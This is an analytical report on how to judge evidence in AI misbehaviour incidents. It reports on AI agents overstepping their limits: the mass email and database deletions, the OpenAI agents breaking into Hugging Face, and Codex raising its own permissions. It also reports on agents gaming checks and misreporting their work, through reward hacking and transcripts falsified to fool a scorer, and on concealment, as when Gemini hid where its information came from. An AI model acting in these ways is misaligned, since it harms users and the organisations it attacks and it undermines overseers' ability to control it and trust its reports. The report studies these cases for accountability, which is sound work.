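The researchers collected 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI alongside a word suggesting misbehaviour or alarm and contained an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model, instructed to keep borderline cases, removed about 95 per cent of them, leaving 183,420. A stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, read each remaining post and scored it from 0 to 9 for evidence of scheming or related behaviour. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more. Many described the same event (112 of them concerned one agent that bulk-deleted a user's emails), and 698 incidents remained after the researchers merged the duplicates.

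| Score | What the score means | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Irrelevant posts, plain errors or misuse, and claims without evidence | not counted |
| 3–4 | Some evidence, but it is incomplete or unclear, or an ordinary explanation remains plausible | not counted |
| 5 | Clear evidence, with error less plausible than a scheming-related explanation, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour minor or the credibility doubtful | 516 |
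| 6 | Strong and credible evidence of behaviour that is limited in scope or severity | 152 |
| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence of multi-step misalignment or notable concealment | 29 |
| 8 | As for 7, but more severe, more strategic, or both misaligned and covert | 1 |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious, strategic and covert behaviour | 0 |

The model defaulted to explaining incidents as ordinary error, and it had instructions to choose the lower score when two seemed plausible. Even so, 74 per cent of the incidents have the lowest score that counts towards the total. If every score was one point too high, correcting them would reduce the total from 698 to 182.

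To check the scoring, two expert reviewers rated 52 posts, and the researchers compared nine models with the reviewers' consensus. They measured agreement with a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − Σ(i − j)²Oᵢⱼ / Σ(i − j)²Eᵢⱼ

Here Oᵢⱼ is the share of posts that got score i from one rater and score j from the other, and Eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance. The statistic is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. It was 0.70 between the two reviewers and 0.77 between Claude Opus 4.6 and their consensus. The comparison slightly favours the model, because the average of two reviewers varies less than either reviewer's scores alone.

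Kappa is also not very sensitive to the errors that matter most here. It squares the differences between scores, so a disagreement between 1 and 7 weighs 36 times as much as one between 4 and 5, even though the line between 4 and 5 decides whether a post counts. As in the MIT team's test, such agreement shows that the model reads posts much as experts do, but not that the posts' explanations are right.

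### Four questions in one score

The score depends on whether the post is authentic, how serious the behaviour was, whether the system hid anything, and whether error is a plausible explanation. Two posts can therefore get the same score for different reasons. One user might share a complete chat in which an agent renames a file it was told to leave alone, while another posts a cropped screenshot of an agent that seems to have lied for hours about a deleted database. Both posts could score 5, the first because the behaviour is minor and the second because the evidence is doubtful. More evidence could raise the second post to 8, but not the first, because an 8 requires more serious behaviour than renaming a file.

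The researchers intended the scores to help decide which posts to investigate, and they warn against treating them as absolute measures of severity or likelihood. They also had the model record the type of evidence, the harm, and the degree of misalignment and covertness in separate fields. An incident editor would learn more from those fields than from the overall score.

An incident can count as "scheming-related" if it involves either misalignment or covertness, and the study defines misalignment to include any action that departs from what the user wanted. In one incident, a user asked Google's coding tool Antigravity to clear a cache, and it deleted everything on the D: drive. The researchers write that the tool misinterpreted the instruction, which makes this a capability failure as this report uses the term. They acknowledge that limited capability may better explain several of the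 most harmful cases, and that scheming is difficult to establish conclusively in any individual incident.

Press summaries were less careful. Briefly's *Number of AI chatbots ignoring human instructions increasing, study says*, an extract on a news aggregator, describes "nearly 700 real-world cases of AI scheming". TechCentral.ie's *UK research reveals how AI chatbots are increasingly ignoring human instructions* (2026) calls them cases of "AI misuse", which implies that people were responsible, and Common Dreams reported that chatbots were "going rogue". More accurately, the cases were 698 user-reported incidents for which a language model rated a scheming-related explanation as more plausible than ordinary error.

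The technology columnist Satyen Bordoloi made the opposite mistake by dividing 698 by roughly 180,000 and concluding that AI systems show no scheming more than 99 per cent of the time. The 183,420 posts are a selection of complaints, not a sample of ordinary use, so the fraction can't show that misbehaviour is either rare or common. Bordoloi also argues that failures of capability or permission could explain all 698 cases. That is a fair warning about any single case, but it doesn't establish that such failures caused all of them.

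Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts that passed the first screen increased only 1.7-fold. The researchers accept that wider use of agents or a change in what people report could explain some of the increase. The Centre's Loss of Control Observatory has continued the count, and OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) reports more than 300 incidents for July 2026. According to Eastern Eye (2026), most of that year's cases came from software developers.

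Few people post transcripts of an agent that followed its instructions, so the collection contains almost no ordinary runs for comparison. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes a similar complaint by Summerfield and colleagues that many laboratory tests of scheming lack control conditions, although a laboratory can at least add those later.

### What a screenshot, a share link and a full log can prove

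| Type of copy | What it can show | What may be missing or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Words or commands that appeared on the screen | Everything outside the frame; someone may have altered the image |
| Share link | A longer conversation, hosted on the developer's site | Instructions saved elsewhere, and actions outside the chat |
| Complete agent log | Prompts, outputs and tool actions in order | The state of the systems the agent acted on, and the cause of each output |

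The researchers consider share links highly reliable because users can't doctor the transcript. But a user may have asked for the strange behaviour in a saved instruction that the link doesn't show. Screenshots are easier to fake, but they are often the only public record of a coding agent's work on someone's own computer.

In the online shop case, a genuine screenshot of the deletion command would support propositions 1 and 2, that the deletion happened and that the agent's action caused it. Only a complete and genuine log could show whether the agent still had the ban on touching live data in its context. People can edit a log kept on their own machine, and the intrusion at Hugging Face involved falsified logs.

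### The agent that attacked a maintainer

The only incident that scored 8 began in February 2026, when an agent called MJ Rathbun offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that lets language models act through a computer with little supervision. Willison (2026) describes the change as a minor performance improvement. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the library, rejected it. The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice.

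Shambaugh investigated whether a person had written or ordered the attack. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* analyses the agent's public record on the code-hosting site GitHub, which shows 59 hours of continuous activity, with the attack eight hours in. This is strong evidence against a human pretending to be an agent, since few people work at regular intervals for two and a half days. It is very weak evidence about whether the agent acted alone or on an order, because its operator could have sent a message at any time.

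The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and described sending the agent only short messages, such as "you respond, dont ask me". One line of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", presumably with a "not" missing.

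The operator also published the agent's "soul document", a file of standing instructions that worked as its system prompt. It called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it not to stand down, not to let humans "bully or intimidate" it, and not to be an "asshole". The instructions therefore encouraged confrontation but also prohibited, in vague terms, the kind of confrontation that occurred.

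*Scheming in the wild* treats the file as evidence that the operator had not designed the agent to behave this way, and favours strategic misalignment over malicious prompting as the explanation. Careless prompting is a third possibility, since an agent told to push back and left free to answer as it liked may have done roughly what its instructions encouraged.

Shambaugh estimates in The Shamblog a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted autonomously, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was posing as an AI. Entering the 75 per cent in an incident record as the likelihood of misalignment would be a mistake, because it covers both cases where the operator wrote the agent's combative file and cases where the agent gradually rewrote the file itself, which OpenClaw allows. If an editor accepted the 75 per cent but thought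 there was only an even chance that an autonomous attack went beyond what the instructions invited, the likelihood of misalignment would be 0.75 × 0.5, or about 38 per cent.

The soul document needs checking. It matches a copy that the agent had posted, apart from some missing lines at the end, but the operator could also publish on the agent's blog, so both copies may come from the operator. Shambaugh points out that the whole account could be invented and that the only public activity logs are on GitHub. The operator didn't know when the line about not standing down was added to the file. Dated versions of the file and a record of the operator's messages would help most. The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so no single developer has the complete record.

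News coverage introduced another error. The extract on Briefly says the agent tried to shame its "human controller", but Shambaugh had no control over it. The mistake makes an attack on a stranger look like an attack on the agent's own operator, which would be much stronger evidence of a goal the operator did not intend.

### Replit and the value of a confession

In the Replit case, many reports treated the agent's own explanation as evidence. In July 2025, the agent deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, during a code freeze. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. When Lemkin asked why it had deleted the data, the agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", Tom's Hardware reported. At his request, it also rated the severity of the disaster at 95 out of 100.

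The agent told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work, but he recovered the data. The Stack quotes text, apparently from Replit's documentation, stating that a rollback includes database changes. Some headlines called the agent's claim a lie. According to Fortune, Lemkin thought the agent might have made the claim up or might not have known about the recovery options. A log showing that the agent had read the documentation or tried a rollback before making the claim could help to decide between these explanations. Without a log, the mistake mainly shows that the agent's statements about its own situation were unreliable. Its claim to have panicked is harder to check than its claim about the rollback.

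Replit's response suggests another cause. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database, and announced that the company would automatically separate development and production databases. If the agent mistook the live database for a development copy, it might not have applied the freeze to it, although Lemkin had also told it not to make changes without permission. Whether or not the agent made that mistake, the lack of separation between the databases made the damage possible.

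The confession did little to settle how the event should be classified. A language model labelled *Incident 1152* in the AI Incident Database as a lack of capability and as unintentional. *Scheming in the wild* appears to count the same deletion at least twice among its 698 incidents, because the researchers split a group of Replit posts into separate events. Two of those events, from October and December 2025, describe the deletion, which took place in July, before the study period began.

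Like the PocketOS agent, Replit's could have written its confession from the visible facts, without access to whatever caused the deletion. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum, while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached its correct answer, it described carrying the 1, as children learn to do at school, which was not the method it had used.

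Some attributions in the transcript study depend almost entirely on the agent's confession. In one incident listed under power-seeking, an agent recommended a software design that kept it in a central role. When the user challenged it, the agent admitted to a "control bias", and without that admission the incident would be only questionable technical advice.

An investigator could check whether a confession is informative by giving the same model the same log with a false accusation. If the shop's agent confesses to deleting the orders out of spite as readily as to deleting them to pass the test, neither confession helps identify the motive.

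### What a chain of thought can show

A chain of thought is better evidence than a confession because the model writes it before acting and before anyone has accused it. But it may still leave out what influenced the model. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers put hints about the answer into multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its chain of thought only 25 per cent of the time on average. For DeepSeek's R1, the figure was 39 per cent. An editor therefore can't rule out misalignment just because the chain of thought shows no sign of it.

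*Scheming in the wild* advises extra caution with incidents that depend mainly on a chain of thought, because a line about concealing something may not reflect what drove the output. Users also may not see the original chain of thought. Claude's interface shows a summary that another model wrote, so a screenshot of Claude's "thought process" shows that summary rather than the original text.

The reasoning can still be informative even if it isn't a true account of motive. A model generates each word from the text before it, including its own reasoning. If the shop's agent writes "the user said not to touch live data" just before the deletion, the ban was in the text it was working from, so a lost instruction is a poor explanation for the deletion.

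Actions and reasoning can therefore separate causes that neither could separate alone. Let a be the deletion, r the reasoning that came before it, M misalignment and E a capability failure. Then

P(a, r | M) / P(a, r | E) = [P(a | M) / P(a | E)] × [P(r | a, M) / P(r | a, E)]

The likelihood ratio for the deletion alone may be close to 1, because both misalignment and a capability failure can lead to a deletion. Suppose the logged reasoning also includes the ban, a description of the database as live and a statement that an empty table would pass the test. If such reasoning is eight times as likely to precede a deletion under misalignment as under a capability failure, even odds become 8 to 1, or an 89 per cent probability of misalignment. If the reasoning includes the ban but describes the database as a practice copy, the ratio favours a capability failure instead. The factor of eight is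 invented, and a real one would have to come from reruns or from similar cases with known causes.

A few incidents in the transcript study show a model's reasoning followed by an action that fits it. In one, OpenAI's coding agent Codex was running in read-only mode. Codex acknowledged the restriction in its chain of thought, then raised its own permissions and wrote a file. In another, Google's Gemini used stored information about a user and planned in its reasoning to hide where the information came from. It then told the user that it had made a logical inference. If the transcripts are authentic, simple ignorance doesn't easily explain either case.

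*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, tested this on a larger scale. When a second model could read an agent's chain of thought, it was much better at catching the agent cheating on coding tasks than when it saw only the actions and outputs. The researchers then penalised the agent during training for reasoning that revealed cheating. With too much of this training, the agent continued to cheat but no longer wrote down its intention. The value of an innocent-looking chain of thought as evidence therefore depends partly on how the developer trained the model, which a user's log can't show.

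## Developer disclosures and independent investigations

Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have three kinds of information: activity logs, system documentation and access, and details of the agent's tools. The developer usually has more of each than anyone else. A user with the complete log of a deletion, for example, still can't look up how the developer trained the model and may not be able to run the same version again.

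The developer has documentation of the system prompt, safeguards and training, and can run the model itself. Its logs can also include the original chain of thought. In the online shop case, the developer could check whether training had rewarded the agent for passing tests by emptying tables. It could also rerun the task on the exact model version that deleted the orders, even after replacing that version in its public product.

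### Admissions and excuses

The developer also has a strong interest in how the incident is explained. A faulty setting is easier to admit than a model that knowingly broke its rules, because engineers can fix a setting quickly, while a misaligned model casts doubt on every product built on it.

An editor can weigh a developer's statement by comparing how often developers would make it if it were true with how often they would make it if it were false. Suppose developers admit misalignment in 40 per cent of the cases where it was the cause and in 2 per cent of the cases where it wasn't. An admission then multiplies the odds of misalignment by 20, which raises a 50 per cent probability to about 95 per cent. Suppose they also blame a faulty environment in 90 per cent of the cases where that was the cause and in 45 per cent of the cases where it wasn't. That statement only doubles the odds of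 a faulty environment, which raises a 50 per cent probability to about 67 per cent. These percentages are invented, but an admission will be the stronger evidence wherever developers wrongly excuse their models much more often than they wrongly blame them.

It isn't always obvious which statements go against a developer's interest. Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity quoted in Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face*, points out that AI companies want to show both that their models are extraordinarily capable and that they take the risks seriously. A story about a model that got past its developer's security serves both aims. It may also draw attention away from the people who decided how to contain the model. An editor therefore has to weigh each statement in a disclosure separately.

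### The Hugging Face intrusion

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. It had been testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models can exploit software vulnerabilities, with some safeguards switched off and no direct internet access. OpenAI initially reported that the models broke out to get test solutions from Hugging Face, and that all the evidence suggested they were "hyperfocused" on solving the benchmark.

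Several experts took this to mean that the models had obeyed. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," the cybersecurity researcher Alan Woodward says in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. In an interview the day after the disclosure for *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge said he thought the model had followed its goal in an unexpected way without deviating from it. He saw no sign of scheming. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, disagreed with Woodward, telling Scientific American that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task.

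Part of this disagreement is about what counts as misalignment. Ó hÉigeartaigh describes an intended goal pursued by unexpected means. Under the definition used here, unwanted means are enough for misalignment if the developer had made clear that they were unwanted. The experts couldn't check whether OpenAI had done so, because it had published neither the prompts nor the logs. Outside investigators later found that each agent had been instructed to use only one specified vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail. "It did what it was asked" was therefore wrong about the means, although it was a reasonable reading of the first disclosure.

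On 26 August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". It identified four patterns behind them: reward hacking (earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend), persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication between agents, and agents adopting each other's goals.

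This is an admission against interest, and OpenAI supported it with evidence that nobody else had. Its researchers reviewed the training of the internal research model that had done most of the damage. They found that complex cheating had increased during one training run and had sometimes earned reward, and that the more serious forms of unauthorised communication had also increased. This suggests that the model already had a disposition to behave this way before the test began, but no outsider has checked the training analysis.

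OpenAI's technical report also describes the intrusion as an "outlier scenario" that needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. That may be true, but the claim would reassure customers even if it were false. OpenAI's own chronology includes agents leaving one another messages during training in May and gaining unauthorised internet access later that month. An editor can give substantial weight to the admission of misalignment, but much less to the claim that the circumstances were exceptional.

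### What the investigators found

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the AI safety group Redwood Research sent three people to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days between late July and mid-August. They examined about 1,300 transcripts with the original chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

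The investigators' findings on motive differ from OpenAI's first account. They had AI systems label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons per agent. Of these, 97 showed interest in the program that would score their answers, and 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 per cent and solutions for about 30 per cent, although METR warns that the two were often hard to tell apart and that it did not check the labels in detail.

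The scorer mattered to the agents because they had already worked out how to produce correct answers by cheating, and they expected it to read their transcripts and reject any answer not obtained in the intended way. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have just submitted the answers.

This difference in motive matters for proposition 4, that the system understood what it was doing. An agent looking for a solution may have misunderstood the rules of the test, but one that already has the answer and wants to disguise how it got it must have some grasp of the rule it is breaking. In its August account, OpenAI still describes looking up solutions online as "a primary driver", but also acknowledges that agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after finding the correct answer.

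There is also more direct evidence of awareness. One agent wrote in its chain of thought, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned that its task was impossible, that its peers were taking part and that it should continue. METR found no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of the task. A few agents refused to take part, so awareness sometimes affected what they did. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

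The agents that wrote these passages were not simply ignorant, but they could still have mistaken another agent's order for permission. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that training had taught agents to collaborate in some settings, but METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover that question. Orders probably weren't the main explanation, because the labels list a direct assignment or a division of labour as a reason for only 25 of the 100 agents.

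An incident record also has to avoid treating 700 agents as one. "Many of the agents that joined wrote beforehand that the attack was outside their task" is closer to the evidence than "The agents knew the attack was forbidden."

### Falsified transcripts and other limits

The investigators found clear signs of falsification in at least 96 transcripts, roughly 7 per cent of those they examined. In places, these transcripts misreported an action or its result. All the cases they found were small, obvious experiments by agents trying to fool the scorer. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the automated search missed several known cases, and METR cannot rule out subtler falsification.

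The 7 per cent refers to transcripts with at least one false entry, so the share of false entries is far smaller. But an editor who read ten transcripts chosen at random would have about an even chance of picking at least one affected transcript:

1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52

The falsification affected the record of the agents' actions more than the record of their thoughts. METR found that the agents seemed uninterested in altering their chains of thought, which makes the passages about awareness more trustworthy than some of the recorded actions. Investigators can check the recorded actions against records the agents did not control, such as Hugging Face's logs.

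OpenAI's technical report says that no observed attempt to manipulate the record of tool actions affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. This appears to contradict METR, which reports altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave it and understood those transcripts to be the real record. The two documents may refer to different logs. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, so neither document resolves the conflict, and an incident record should mention both accounts.

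To get through more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the attack. These analyst agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, so METR worries that their summaries were too charitable. That bias would tend to hide evidence of awareness, so it doesn't weaken the passages the investigators quote. It is a bigger problem for METR's finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans, because a charitable reader would miss such attempts.

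The selection of transcripts was another problem. OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so by searching for signs of the intrusion, and METR tested for awareness on samples of only 10 to 30 of these. The results show that awareness occurred often in the sample, but they are not enough to estimate how common it was among all 700 attackers. After the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI supplied a much broader set. The investigators checked this set by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the set covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity. An editor can have more confidence in an investigation that tests the developer's selection in this way.

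OpenAI also set the dates, could remove non-public information from the report, and limited verbatim quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR states that, except where noted in the report, nothing important to its conclusions was removed. Unlike Australia's accident investigators, METR could not compel anyone to answer. It took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. It acknowledges that some of its drafting decisions reflected a wish not to discourage developers from inviting investigators in the future, but it stands by its conclusions.

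In late July METR had called for investigators to look for root causes as well as reconstruct events. They would examine whether an incident belongs to a wider pattern, whether the agents would do worse things in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. METR's agreement with OpenAI left out all three questions. Its report is therefore strong independent evidence of what the agents did and wrote, but the only account of where the tendency came from is OpenAI's.

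### Anthropic's changing explanation

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of these runs, which Anthropic grouped into three incidents, a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

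The models were doing exercises that required them to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of text. Their prompt stated that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the environment. Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and tasks). Anthropic added that the distinction was not perfectly sharp, and that it had seen no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

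Much of this explanation is convincing. The prompt was false and placed no limits on where the models could search. A human tester who believed the same prompt might also have attacked the first real system they found. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had to break through a barrier and wrote that they were exceeding their instructions.

But the models' recorded reasoning shows that a false prompt can't be the whole explanation. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked one company in four separate runs, and in all four it eventually recognised that the company's systems were real but continued. Anthropic's summary says that whenever a model recognised a real system and continued, it did so because it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. The detailed account describes such reasoning in only two of the four runs.

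Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it. Early on, the model had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026, and never reconsidered. A third model, which Anthropic used only for internal research, also broke into a real company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the target had nothing to do with the exercise.

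Mythos 5's reasoning has two plausible explanations. The model may have been bad at judging whether its surroundings were real, which would be a capability failure. Or it may have accepted weak evidence because "this is a simulation" was the conclusion that let it finish the task, which would suggest misalignment. Investigators could test this by giving the model the same clues in a task it could finish only if its surroundings were real. A model that is bad at judging the clues should still conclude it is in a simulation. If it instead decides its surroundings are real, the task is influencing its judgement.

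Anthropic later changed its explanation in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, which also discusses a separate incident in testing by the UK AI Security Institute. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, Anthropic attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security "as well as two alignment issues". These were motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* goes further, describing the company's September assessment as contradicting its July explanation. But the August wording keeps the operational failure and adds the models' behaviour as a second cause. The revision deserves more weight because Anthropic had reason to prefer its first version.

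The number of incidents also rose, from the three disclosed in July to four. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search had missed a set of transcripts, which included a January incident involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else of similar or greater severity. Because the count depends on the search, an editor should record when a disclosure was published and how the developer searched.

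### Tests that separate the causes

An investigator with access to the model can change one possible cause at a time and run the task again.

| Change in the rerun | If the behaviour stops | If it continues |
|---|---|---|
| State the limits more clearly | Unclear instructions may have contributed, or the model may give explicit orders more weight than its other aims | Misunderstood instructions become a weaker explanation |
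| Repair the environment | The fault helped to trigger the behaviour, but the model may still have known it was breaking a rule | The fault was not necessary |
| Tell the model truthfully that the target is real | A false belief probably contributed | The false belief was not necessary |
| Change nothing | The behaviour may be rare, or the rerun may not match the original | The runs give a rate to compare with the other rows |

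OpenAI's data include something close to the second test. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and some of these are probably impossible. They made up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

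This is good evidence that impossible tasks helped trigger the behaviour. It does not rule out misalignment, because an agent can respond to an impossible task by giving up or reporting the problem.

OpenAI also ran a version of the first test. After the incident, it built an evaluation of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task. In preliminary experiments, giving the model the harness and system prompt used in OpenAI's products could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100. By the formula climate scientists use for heatwaves, the missing prompt and harness would account for more than 99 per cent of the risk.

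That figure is more useful for preventing another intrusion than for explaining this one. OpenAI changed the prompt and the harness together, so the result does not separate their effects. The product prompt encourages models to stay within bounds and avoid harm, but the original instructions had already restricted the agents' methods. The new prompt may have outweighed the model's other aims, as a clearer prompt may have done when it stopped Gemini 2.5 Pro from resisting shutdown. The large drop is therefore compatible with misalignment in the original runs.

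The obvious way to rerun Anthropic's incidents would be to tell the model that it is connected to the internet and list the systems it must leave alone. Anthropic thinks clear limits would probably have kept Claude off the internet, but it reports no such test in its July account. Anthropic also warns against reading too much into the differences between its three models, because each faced a different exercise.

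Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. An investigator would need roughly 70,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing an event that rare at least once (about 3/p runs, where p is the probability in each run). The rate in the exercises that went wrong must be much higher, since four of the six runs came from a single exercise. Investigators should therefore repeat the exact exercise, if possible from just before the decision in question. Even then, if 200 runs pass without a repeat, they can conclude only that the rate is probably below 3/200, or 1.5 per cent.

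Security measures can prevent these tests. After the intrusion, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal model that powered about 95 per cent of the agents involved. METR couldn't run it, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either. The precaution was sensible, but investigators had to study the main model through its transcripts. OpenAI has kept the model, so reruns may still be possible, and an incident record should describe this evidence as withheld rather than lost.

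### What reporting laws require

The law requires developers to report some incidents long before they could finish such tests. Under the European Union's AI Act, a provider must report a serious incident involving a high-risk system once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one. The EU's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models sets a similar threshold and also asks for a root-cause analysis. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. In the version the state legislature passed in June 2025, the reporting period could start as soon as a developer had enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred.

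These thresholds mostly concern propositions 1 and 2, that the event happened and that the system's action produced it. A developer can meet them without knowing why the system acted, and OpenAI's report on misalignment came five weeks after its first disclosure. An editor should not treat a legal filing as a finding about why the system acted unless it includes evidence for that.

One category in California's law comes closer to addressing motive. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The falsified ExploitGym transcripts would be hard to classify. The agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer, and METR found little sign that they were trying to deceive people. Whether that counts as subverting the developer's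 monitoring depends on what the agents were trying to achieve, which a log of their actions alone would not establish.

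## Which grade each tier of evidence should permit

Two editors with the same two news stories, screenshot and company legal filing might well enter different confidence levels. No public AI incident database appears to have a rule for choosing between them. The limits below are a proposal, not established practice. They build on the American definitions of low, moderate and high confidence, on the view of Mastrandrea and colleagues that evidence is most robust when several independent lines agree, and on the Australian accident investigators' refusal to name a cause from general experience alone.

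The limits apply to claims of misalignment, which require both propositions 3 and 4 to be true. A few reliable news reports can still justify high confidence that a deletion happened.

| Best evidence available | Highest permitted confidence | What an editor needs to reach it | What lowers the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press account | Low | A source who saw the agent's instructions or output | All the articles share one origin, or none covers the instructions |
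| Screenshot | Low | The request and the action both in the frame | Cropping, or signs of editing |
| Complete, verifiable log with its system prompt | Moderate | A match with records the user could not alter | Gaps before the harmful action, or missing saved instructions |
| Developer disclosure without underlying data | Moderate | A specific account of what the developer checked | An explanation that suits the developer |
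| Independent investigation with logs and reruns | High | The original model version, and transcripts that the investigators chose or checked | Few reruns, or questions the developer ruled out |

Press accounts and screenshots usually give only fragmentary evidence of motive, which the American definitions treat as a basis for low confidence. A complete log is much better evidence, but it covers only one run. If a developer releases no data, readers have only its word. Outside investigators can rerun the task and check the behavior themselves.

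Each limit is a maximum, and much of the evidence will merit a lower grade. A genuine log that doesn't mention the ban on touching live data doesn't justify moderate confidence that the agent ignored the ban. When a record has several kinds of evidence, the strongest kind relevant to the claim sets the limit. METR's investigators, for example, had logs of the Hugging Face intrusion but could not rerun the main model, so the rule would normally limit their findings on motive to moderate confidence.

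For developer disclosures, the direction of the likely bias matters most. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) discusses trials of the malaria drug primaquine in which doctors knew who was taking it. Knowing this should have made them blame more symptoms on the drug, yet the trials found no increase in side effects. The bias could not explain the result, so the reviewers did not downgrade the evidence. OpenAI's likely bias is to play down misalignment, so its admission that its models' actions were misaligned can likewise stay at moderate, while its claim that the circumstances were exceptional should drop to low.

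The rule does not cap likelihood when evidence is weak. A cap would prevent editors from combining "almost certainly" with low confidence, which NIU considers nonsensical, but it would also force an editor who believes a cause is 90 per cent likely to print a lower figure. It is better to check the estimate against the bound q ≤ 2(1 − p), where p is the editor's estimate and q is the chance that the missing log would lower it to 50 per cent or less. For an estimate of 95 per cent, q can be at most 10 per cent, so an editor who thinks that chance is higher has set the estimate too high.

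Reviewers in medicine use a similar method, GRADE, to rate the certainty of evidence about treatments. Randomised trials start at high certainty and other studies at low. Reviewers then mark the evidence down for problems such as bias, or up for a large effect. It goes up one level if a treatment at least doubles or halves a risk, and two if it changes the risk more than fivefold. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* notes criticism of these unequal starting points. *Does immediate dentin sealing influence postoperative sensitivity* describes a variant in which both kinds of study start at high, and reviewers use a detailed questionnaire about bias to mark down the non-randomised ones. Guyatt and colleagues report that review teams often use the questionnaire's first version incorrectly. Incident editors have less time and training, which is a reason for them to prefer the cruder method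 of unequal starting points.

### Working out the likelihood

Suppose that, before reading anything about the case, an editor puts the probability that misalignment was a cause of a deletion like the one at the online shop at 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9. Each new piece of evidence multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence is if misalignment was a cause, divided by how probable it is if only the rival causes were at work. All the numbers here are invented.

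The editor first reads a news story in which the shop's owner says the agent was told to leave live data alone. Owners would often say this whatever the cause, so the ratio is only 1.2. The programmer then releases a verifiable log, which has a ratio of 4 because it shows that the text the agent was working from included both the ban and the database's live status. Finally, outside investigators rerun the task and find that the deletions almost stop when an empty table no longer passes the test. This finding has a ratio of 8.

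1/9 × 1.2 = 0.133, or 12 per cent

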